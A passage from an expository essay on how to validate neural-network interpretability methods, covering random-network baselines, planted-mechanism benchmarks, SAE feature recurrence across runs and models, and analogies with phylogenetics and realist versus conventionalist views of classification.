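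They did match the trained SAE, at 0.70, when a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single latent. But this test uses only the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder, and their encoder was trained. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept fairly well by luck.

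### Choosing a random baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers run the same method on the real network and on *B* random ones, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first example uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing, but at no layer was their performance statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies. On identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical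 information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations on their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings alone, and by the last layers they were about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. If the embeddings had been random too, researchers could not have told how much of the information about location came from the layers.

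A comparison is therefore informative only about whatever the baseline removes.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a better result on the real system suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The probe is not just fitting noise |
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training matters |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The token vectors | The layers add to the embeddings |
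| One block random | The rest of the network | That block matters |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles | The individual neurons matter |
| Earlier checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training matters |
| SAE with frozen directions | The trained network | Learning the directions matters |

Some baselines are useless for some claims. Rotating the activations is a good test of a claim about single neurons, but it makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match. Beating any of these baselines is limited evidence in the same way as a low PTP. If a method finds sparser parts in a trained network than in a random one, training has probably left structure that the method responds to, but the method could still have divided that structure in the wrong places.

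### A virus with a recorded family tree

To test whether a method divides things correctly, researchers need a case where they know the answer. In 1992, David Hillis and colleagues published such a case for living organisms. They grew a single culture of bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that increases mutations. They split the culture repeatedly and recorded every split, ending with eight lineages and an outgroup. These nine lineages could be connected in 135,135 different unrooted trees. The team then mapped where certain enzymes cut each virus's DNA and ran five tree-building methods on the maps.

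All five methods recovered the true branching order, although they gave different branch lengths. Parsimony also reconstructed the ancestors' maps, and more than 98% of the reconstructed sites matched those of the actual ancestors.

This is strong evidence that the methods can work on real DNA. But one of the five was a clustering method of the kind pheneticists used, which is reliable only when all lineages change at similar rates. Hillis and colleagues split their lineages at regular intervals and grew them under the same conditions, which made the test easy for clustering. Macmillan Learning's *The Accuracy of Phylogenetic Analysis* suggests varying the number of generations between splits to make the problem harder. Sousa (2008) grew a less symmetrical T7 tree, and the results suggest that short internal branches may cause more errors than theory predicts.

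Another known tree is that of the Caminalcules, imaginary animals that Joseph Camin drew in the 1960s, evolving them on paper by rules he considered realistic. There were 29 living species and 48 fossil ones. Camin kept the tree to himself and asked other people to reconstruct it. He noticed that the reconstructions closest to the true tree were those that needed the fewest evolutionary changes, which helped lead him and Sokal to propose parsimony. Sokal published the true tree in 1983 and used it to compare phenetic and cladistic methods.

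In the case of the Caminalcules, parsimony could recover a history that the investigators had not been told. But Camin had decided how often a feature would change and how often it would evolve twice. If he imagined evolution as involving fairly few changes, the tree with the fewest changes would come close to his. If he had made the rates of change as unequal as those in Felsenstein's example, parsimony could have produced the wrong tree.

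### Networks with planted mechanisms

Parameter decomposition began with tests of this sort. Braun and colleagues tried APD on the small network that stores five features in two dimensions. Each feature has its own column of weights, and APD found five components that closely matched these columns. The later stochastic version recovered the expected components more accurately and worked on somewhat larger toy networks.

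These tests show that the methods can find the decomposition they are designed to find, which isn't trivial given how sensitive APD was to its settings. They are weaker evidence that this is the right decomposition to look for. The columns count as the "true" mechanisms because each is needed only when its own feature is present, and APD selects them for the same reason. As with the identity matrix discussed earlier, different inputs could make another division of the same weights the sparsest, and researchers would presumably then call that division the ground truth.

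Researchers can also misunderstand the small trained networks they use as known cases. Another network used to test APD seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. In 2025, Jai Bhagat, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues traced its unexpectedly good performance to unintended mixing between its inputs. When they removed the mixing, the network did no better than one that computed only half the functions.

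Building the network directly avoids this problem. *Tracr*, which David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that counts or sorts tokens, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know from the program what each part of the network does. However, the compiler normally gives each variable its own portion of the residual stream, so the compiled network is much tidier than a trained one, in which features may overlap.

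For *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues trained transformers by gradient descent to match chosen algorithms under interchange interventions. The weights therefore look more like those of ordinary networks, but the researchers still know which components perform which steps. One of the networks was trained to implement a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

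Their training procedure also stops components outside the planted circuit from affecting the output. Researchers need this rule to be sure that the planted circuit is the only one, but it also removes the backup pathways that make circuits hard to identify. A method that returns only one small circuit would do well on such a network, but on GPT-2 it would miss most of the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found.

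Planted features can also expose failures. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, showing that recovery was possible. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction error alone would not have distinguished them. Yet TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The features they missed were mostly the rare ones.

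### Testing the benchmarks

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers compare SAEs using indirect tests, many collected in the SAEBench suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied both kinds of control to these tests.

Two of them did badly. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then switches off the latents that matter most for one class and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

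Chanin first ran the tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents switched off, the average TPP score was 0.094, but a single run per SAE could reliably distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differed by at least 0.083. He then scored SAEs at many points during their training. With 500 latents switched off, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

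For the test with known answers, he used artificial activations with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and assumed they should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The table shows how well each test's ranking of the SAEs agreed with a ranking by how closely their directions matched the true features. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none and −1 means a reversed ranking.

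| Test | 10 latents off | 100 latents off | 500 latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAEs | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP agreed better with the ground truth when it tested features that the SAEs should not have learned, so it was probably measuring something other than the SAEs' quality. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features. With 10 latents turned off, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting.

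The most reliable test was a version of *sparse probing*, which measures how well a few latents can identify a concept. This version uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, but even it could not always distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, using three training runs of each, only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each set of runs.

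Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that a trained SAE and one with a frozen decoder scored almost the same on sparse probing. They used the original five datasets, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the two results are compatible, because a test can rank ordinary SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a high score to an SAE with random directions, if its scores don't depend on the directions.

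### From built networks to trained ones

Success on a planted mechanism is a reason to trust a method on a trained network only if the two networks share the properties that the method relies on. A benchmark designer who believes that mechanisms are sparse and separate will probably plant mechanisms of that kind, and a method that looks for them will find them. The designer need not be acting in bad faith, since it is hard to write down a ground truth without first deciding what a mechanism is.

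The results change when designers plant a different structure. Testing on a single benchmark would have hidden three reversals. Two were in Chanin and colleagues' toy case of absorption and Mayner's tests of coactivation. The third was in Chanin's audit, where reasonable changes to the artificial data moved SCR's agreement with the truth from 0.90 to −0.10.

A more useful test would therefore plant structures that a method's simplicity criterion is likely to get wrong. For VPD, one could build a network that handles "not" and "never" with a single detector and see whether the loss on frequently used subcomponents splits the detector in two. For circuit discovery, one could plant two pathways that do the same job. Once researchers know what makes a method fail, they can look for those conditions in a trained network, just as systematists can look for long branches. For example, they can easily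 measure how often two latents fire together, and they can find at least some backup pathways by ablating components in combination.

A method that fails on a built network may still work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features were independent and packed into only 100 dimensions, while a language model has thousands of dimensions and features that occur together in regular ways. They argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That is plausible for correlated features, because correlation worsens absorption, but extra dimensions could make recovery easier by reducing interference.

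These benchmarks cannot test whether a language model's activations are sums of feature directions. In every artificial dataset used to test SAEs here, each activation is such a sum because the researchers generated it that way. The data can show whether an SAE would find features of this kind if a language model had them, but whether a model has them must be tested on the model itself.

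## What recurrence across runs and models shows

If a language model really has the features that an SAE finds, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too, and some might turn up in other language models. Researchers often treat this recurrence as a sign that the features are real. What recurrence shows depends on how the two sets of features are related.

Rerunning one method on one network tests whether its results are stable. If the same parts recur, they don't depend on chance details of the run, although they may still be artifacts of the method. Recurrence across models can have different origins. Developers often fine-tune one base model for several purposes, and the resulting models may share a part because they all inherited it. This resembles homology, such as the forelimb bones that humans and bats inherited from a common ancestor. If developers trained two models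 separately from scratch, each must have acquired the part independently. This resembles homoplasy, such as the wings that birds and bats evolved separately. Homoplasy misleads anyone reconstructing ancestry, but it can show that two lineages faced the same demands.

### Rerunning one method on one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs for each model on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the SAEs' starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one-to-one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

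By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

A realist might reply that the model has more features than one SAE can hold, so each run finds a different selection. That selection can't be purely random, because some latents must turn up in almost every run and others in almost none. If each SAE drew its features at random from one long list, a 42% overlap between two SAEs would mean that each held about 42% of the list. Only about 1% of latents would then go unmatched in all eight other SAEs (0.58 to the eighth power), whereas 35% did.

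Some of the unmatched latents seemed interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description was right about 87% of the time when judging which passages activated the latent. Its paired latent in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A researcher who trained only the first SAE could easily have reported this latent as a feature of the model, but would probably have missed it by training only the second.

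The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of Llama's structure is real. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses. Their results are strong evidence against an exhaustive list, but they don't explain why some latents recur across runs.

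### Stable subspaces beneath unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

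Switching off random sets of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off random sets of unstable ones, even though the researchers made the unstable sets four times as large to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Descriptions of unstable latents were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

An unstable latent could be an accident of training, or it could belong to one of many equally good descriptions of a region that every SAE finds. Any two directions at an angle to each other can serve as axes for a plane, as in the earlier example of the identity matrix. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, even though the individual directions didn't match. They then built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100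 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. The unstable directions effectively fill about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so we should expect some agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown how instability can arise but haven't shown that all of it arises this way.

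Their most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on it could still score highly on interpretability, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but few of their latents were stable. Stability therefore reflects something GPT-2 acquired in training, but it doesn't show that the SAE divided that structure correctly. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were the most repeatable in the comparison, with up to 81% of latents stable and almost none unstable, but that penalty rewards absorption.

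Parameter decomposition raises the same issue. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs of VPD by finding each subcomponent's closest match in another run and averaging the similarities.

| What they compared | Average best similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
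| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 | – |

The figure of 0.28 exaggerates how much the pieces differ, because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of the directions they read multiplied by that of the directions they write. Pieces that agree at 0.7 on both score only 0.49. Even so, VPD is much less repeatable than transcoders trained layer by layer, though it gives a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues say that faithfulness to the network's computation probably matters more than consistency across seeds. This is reasonable, because a method that ignored the network and always returned the same list would be perfectly consistent.

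*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking for the level of description that stays the same across runs and models. Individual latents may vary while their subspace persists, and a circuit's components may change while its algorithm persists. This is good advice, but a description that is vague enough will recur everywhere. For example, "some part of the network processes punctuation" would be true whatever the seed. A stable description is informative only if it also rules something out, such as a particular effect of an intervention.

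### Models with a common ancestor

Biologists who classify species have to infer common ancestors, but AI developers can save the base models they fine-tune. If two fine-tuned models share a circuit, researchers with access to their base model can check whether it already had the circuit. If it did, and both models kept the circuit through fine-tuning, the similarity is inherited. Finding the circuit in ten models fine-tuned from that base model would show that it survives fine-tuning, but would be evidence of only one origin.

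Two networks that start out the same may not end up alike. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image networks that began with identical weights. One network learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

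Within 10,000 updates of this shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs had reached at least 97% accuracy, with no more than 0.2 percentage points between the two networks. Their internal representations still differed. Mutlu compared them with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale. When the pairs matched in accuracy, their average CKA was 0.861, and the two networks disagreed on about 3% of images. In a separate test with five pairs, CKA was 0.810 after 50,000 shared updates, so the difference had not faded.

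Because each pair had the same starting weights and the same final training, the difference between the two networks must have started with the earlier order of the digits. But small disturbances can grow during training, so a trivial change, such as swapping two early batches, might produce as large a difference. The differences also had little effect on how well the networks' activations distinguished the digits. With 500 labelled examples per digit, simple classifiers trained on either network's activations scored within half a percentage point of each other.

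Mutlu's networks are tiny, and their common ancestor had random weights, so they had no learned mechanisms to inherit. The experiment still shows that similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar parts, even when networks share an architecture and final task. It also shows that a part can be real without recurring, since one network's history may produce it and another's may not.

SAEs can also share a starting point. An earlier study matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, so they think the matches probably depended on this choice. The shared seed may have made the SAEs resemble one another to some extent, regardless of what the layers contained.

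### Number representations in separately trained models

The most detailed case of recurrence across separately trained models is how they represent numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treated a model's embeddings of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as a signal and measured how strongly it repeats at different intervals. They found spikes at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers such as Llama 3, models with other designs such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

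A spike at 10 is not enough to show that a model has learned to recognise a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the last digit from models' embeddings, and scored them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The classifiers scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on a Gated DeltaNet, which processes text differently. They scored about zero on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though its spike was larger than the transformer's.

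A toy embedding shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a line, and each number's position is its last digit plus *B* times its tens digit. Whatever *B* is, numbers that end in 3 average one unit above numbers that end in 2, so the strength of the pattern that repeats every 10 numbers doesn't depend on *B*. The position equals the last digit when *B* is 0, but when *B* is 1, the numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 all share position 3, so their last digits can't be read from it. Fu and colleagues prove that the spike at period 10 is necessary for a linear classifier to read the last digit, but not sufficient.

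When the text used to train the transformer was changed, the spikes always remained, but the ability to read the last digit sometimes disappeared.

| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77 |
| Only one number per sequence | 45 |
| Only two tokens of context | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |

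The spikes therefore reflect how often people write each number. A table of those frequencies has the same spikes, so finding them across language models is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. For the last digit to be readable, the model also has to learn from the words and numbers around each number. Its architecture matters too, since the LSTM succeeded once the researchers added residual connections like a transformer's.

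Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on nothing but addition. When numbers were long enough to span several tokens, both training algorithms they tried produced embeddings from which the last digit was easy to read. Each output token then holds three digits of the answer, so the model has to add the numbers and discard multiples of 1,000, which favours patterns whose periods divide 1,000 evenly. When every number fitted in one token, the task imposed no such requirement, and the embeddings varied with the seed and the training algorithm. This kind of requirement can thus make separate runs converge.

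### Images, text and a shared model of reality

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a far broader claim about recurrence, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains the reasoning behind it. Things that occur together in the world also occur together in pictures and descriptions, so a model that learns which things occur together should arrive at the same relations from either source, as long as neither loses too much information.

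Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 images paired with captions. For each pair, they listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

Some measures of similarity would rise with model size even if the representations had nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that CKA gives unrelated activations a score above zero, and that this score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

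To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

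The share of matching neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared a vision model with a language model and found that about 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours matched among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and two models may share a picture of a car as a neighbour because it is the only car there. Among 15 million, a match requires both models to place the same car closest out of many similar ones.

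Some decline is unsurprising because this test is much harder, but pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items regardless of collection size, agreement between vision and language models held steady. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information doesn't fully explain the gap.

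In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement about convergence to the use of different criteria for similarity. They arrange these criteria in a lattice by strength, and argue that the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement on the strongest, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. As with the pheneticists' coefficients, whether two representations are similar depends on the respect in which they are compared. There is good evidence that models converge on broad categories, but not that they converge on a single representation of reality.

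### What independent origins can show

When a mechanism recurs across networks, the number of independent origins matters more than the number of models. Birds, for example, inherited their wings from a common ancestor, so all bird species together count as one origin of wings.

Language models trained from scratch don't inherit parts from one another, but they learn from much of the same internet text and often share an architecture. They are not independent samples. Suppose the results for any two models have a correlation of *r*. An average over *n* models is then only as informative as an average over

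*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. Nobody knows the right correlation for a given feature, but a long list of models is clearly weaker evidence than it looks. Koepke and colleagues make a related point when they say that broad agreement between image and text models is to be expected from overlapping internet data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the further possibility that some of the apparent alignment comes from spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

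The biological categories are less distinct than the contrast between forelimbs and wings suggests. *Descent with modification* (Hall, 2003) argues that all organisms are related to some degree, and that features which evolved separately may still share much of their development. Hall describes a continuum from homology through reversals and vestiges to parallelism, and classifies only convergence as true homoplasy. He adds that this won't change how systematists identify homoplasy when they build evolutionary trees.

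Fu and colleagues compare the spikes in number embeddings to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which evolved separately. Parallel evolution may be a closer comparison for two transformers with similar tokenizers and training text, because they build their parts from much the same materials. The analogy is limited, though, because models can share much of their design and training data without descending from the same trained weights. Such descent is a documented fact about two models, whereas their design and data can be more or less similar.

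Theory also gives a reason to expect convergence. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks where, at each of two neighbouring layers, one network's activations are a linear transformation of the other's. They prove that any neuron in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task actually uses must then match an individual neuron in the other network, apart from rescaling. If the task forces a layer to use at least *m* of its *d* neurons in this way, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's neurons must match.

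If a layer needs 90 neurons, the guarantee covers 90% of the layer when it has 100 neurons, but only 9% when it has 1,000. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for networks that solve hard tasks with no more neurons than they need. A language model may have more than it needs, and the theorem assumes the linear match. The theorem supports the idea that hard tasks narrow the range of solutions, but we can't use it to work out how narrow the range is for a particular model.

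*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence should be only partial, with systems developing similar representations where their data, architecture and goals overlap and different ones where they don't. On this view, a representation that doesn't recur isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may suit one system's circumstances. This hypothesis fits the number experiments better than the hypothesis of a single ideal representation. But it is also easier to satisfy, because almost any pattern of similarity fits some overlap in data, architecture and goals.

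To test whether a constraint explains why a mechanism recurs, researchers can change that constraint alone and predict what will stop recurring. Fu and colleagues trained models to add in other number systems. In base 15, the models' embeddings grouped numbers by their remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of by 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, which has only one prime factor, no such groups appeared. The periods that recur in models trained on addition therefore come partly from the way people write numbers. Comparing models trained only in base 10, however many, would not have revealed this.

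## Realist and conventionalist positions

Interpretability researchers can agree about the result of every intervention anyone has tried on a network and still disagree about what its parts are. Similarly, Mayr and the cladists agreed about which organisms descended from which but grouped crocodiles and birds differently. Philosophers of biology have worked out in some detail which disagreements in biology are about facts.

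### What ancestry settles

Realists about groups defined by descent hold that lineages split in a particular order, whatever anyone believes. The epigraph to *Bushes in the Tree of Life* calls the result "one true tree of life". But the article explains that when splits came close together and many traits evolved more than once, even vastly more of the usual data may not reveal that order.

Biologists rank cats as a family and carnivores as an order, but they could promote cats to an order without changing any claim about the ancestors of cats. Haber, Berensen and Cooper defend the established view that the higher ranks are conventions. The philosopher Michael Devitt had pointed out that biologists still find these ranks useful. Haber and his co-authors reply that a formal system can stay useful after people have abandoned the theory behind it.

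*Deep Conventionalism about Evolutionary Groups* (Barker and Velasco, 2013) argues that convention affects which groups of organisms fit a definition, not only how those groups are ranked. It claims that definitions of a kind of group usually contain *suppressed variables*, which someone has to specify before the definition can pick out particular groups. Most biologists assume instead that once they agree on a definition, the facts alone determine which groups fit it.

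In one thought experiment, two populations, North and South, live on either side of a mountain. On one common definition, populations form a unit if they respond to evolutionary pressures more like each other than like outsiders. During a series of droughts, genes for retaining moisture spread from 1% to 35% of both populations, while neighbouring populations show no such increase. North and South therefore form a unit when judged by this trait. But a gene sequence that makes better use of sunlight spreads in North and all the neighbouring populations, and by chance fails to spread in South. They don't form a unit when judged by that trait, and the definition doesn't specify which trait to use.

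Clades have the same problem, because different parts of an organism can have different histories. In the bacteria called Thermotogales, ribosomal RNA and other core genes indicate a shared history with one group of bacteria. Most of the genome does not fit that history, and many of the genes came from archaea, a separate branch of single-celled life. Barker and Velasco conclude that whether Thermotogales is a clade of bacteria, a clade of archaea or no clade at all depends partly on convention.

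One reply is to make the definition more specific, for example by asking only about ribosomal RNA. Barker and Velasco answer that if biologists keep doing this until no variable is left, they get concepts that typically apply to a single group and support no generalisations. That is a good reason to keep the broader concept, but it doesn't make the specific claims less factual. Biologists who disagree about how to classify Thermotogales can still agree about where each of its genes came from.

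Gene transfer between species, which is common in bacteria, also raises doubts about whether life has a single tree. Darwin explained the nested groups that naturalists had found by proposing that evolution branches like a tree, which *What Is the Tree of Life?* calls his Tree of Life hypothesis. Doolittle and Bapteste (2007), in *Pattern pluralism and the Tree of Life hypothesis*, object that there is no independent evidence for a single nested pattern covering all life. Inferred trees can't easily supply that evidence, since tree-building programs return a tree even from shuffled data. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte had already argued against a single objective tree in 2005.

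Franklin-Hall (2010), in *Trashing Life's Tree*, distinguishes two responses to gene transfer. Some biologists refine the tree of life, either by letting it represent only the core genes that species did not exchange or by allowing branches to rejoin. Others, including Doolittle, give up the tree. In a published referee report on Beauregard-Racine and colleagues' *Of woods and webs*, Doolittle remarked that the two sides differ about which processes matter most and how to represent them, "about which there may be no facts", but hardly differ about how genes evolve or even how much transfer has taken place. In his view, what exists are processes that affect one gene or one organism at a time.

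Doolittle is therefore a realist about the history of each gene and close to a conventionalist about the best summary of those histories. These positions are consistent, and they suggest approaching neural networks by asking first what the underlying facts are and then whether those facts single out a set of parts.

### Looking for a counterpart to ancestry

Ancestry gives systematists both facts and a rule for forming groups, which is that each group must consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppressed variables make the rule less decisive than it looks, but it still excludes most possible groups. An ideal counterpart for neural networks would provide both facts and a grouping rule.

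Interventions are the most promising source of facts. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute exactly what it would do if an activation or weight were different, and the result is the same whether or not anyone computes it. For example, it can be a fact that removing a certain attention head changes the answer to a certain prompt, or that either of two pathways is enough on its own. Such facts also support claims about what activations represent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and patching in activations from another input can make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A probe tests only the first condition.

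A component's function can be harder to establish. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, while permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so the immediate effect is a poor measure of what the silenced region contributes. Somewhat similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

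Interventions also provide no rule for dividing a network into parts. The identity matrix, for example, divides equally well into a horizontal and a vertical piece or into two diagonal ones. A researcher can remove a piece from either division, and the network will respond in a definite way. The responses are facts in both cases, and neither set is more basic than the other. Similarly, in Doolittle's view of genomes, there are definite facts about every gene but perhaps none about how to summarise them.

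*Training history* looks more like ancestry. It determines whether a circuit appeared before a certain step, or whether two fine-tuned models inherited it from their base model. But it doesn't determine whether claims about how a network works now are true. The transformers that Tracr compiles from short programs have mechanisms, although nobody trained them. If two training runs ended with identical weights, the networks would perform the same computation on every input, however different their histories. Two bones, by contrast, are homologous only if they share an evolutionary origin, however similar they are.

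Training history determines one division of the weights, but not a useful one. In the plainest kind of gradient descent, each update averages small changes, one for each training example in the batch. The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus a long sum of changes, each from one example at one step. Given the training record, this division is exact and unique. It has more parts than there were training examples, and most of them are small corrections that make sense only together with the others. The division follows the data instead of the computation, as does the lookup table that VPD has to exclude.

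*Structure in the data* is the third candidate. Suppose that in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is equally likely to be followed by either digit. To predict the next digit as well as possible, the only distinction a network must make is between sequences that end in 1 and sequences that end in 0. Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction, extends this idea by grouping past sequences that imply the same probabilities for the future. An addendum to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reports a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield that the resulting description is unique, apart from how it treats some cases of probability zero.

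Here a criterion of simplicity and predictive accuracy picks out a single answer, but that answer describes the sequence, not the network. A network that tracks the last two digits uses three states (00, 01 and 10) when two are enough, and it predicts just as well as one with two. Given the data, every ideal predictor must distinguish a final 1 from a final 0, but the data don't determine whether this particular network has two states or three. A mechanism that makes a network give wrong answers may correspond to nothing in the data.

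| Kind of fact | A claim it can make true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results of interventions | Either A or B is enough for this behaviour | How to group the network's pieces into parts |
| Training history | Both models inherited this circuit | What the circuit does now |
| Structure in the data | Any ideal predictor must distinguish these inputs | How this network distinguishes them |

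A mechanism consists of parts and their causal interactions, so claims about mechanisms depend mainly on interventions. Realists need either a further way to identify the parts or an argument that interventions already identify them.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

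1. The world has regularities, and training data inherit them.
2. If a network predicts new data well, it has probably learned something close to those regularities, since its success would otherwise be a miracle.
3. The structures it has learned amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour.
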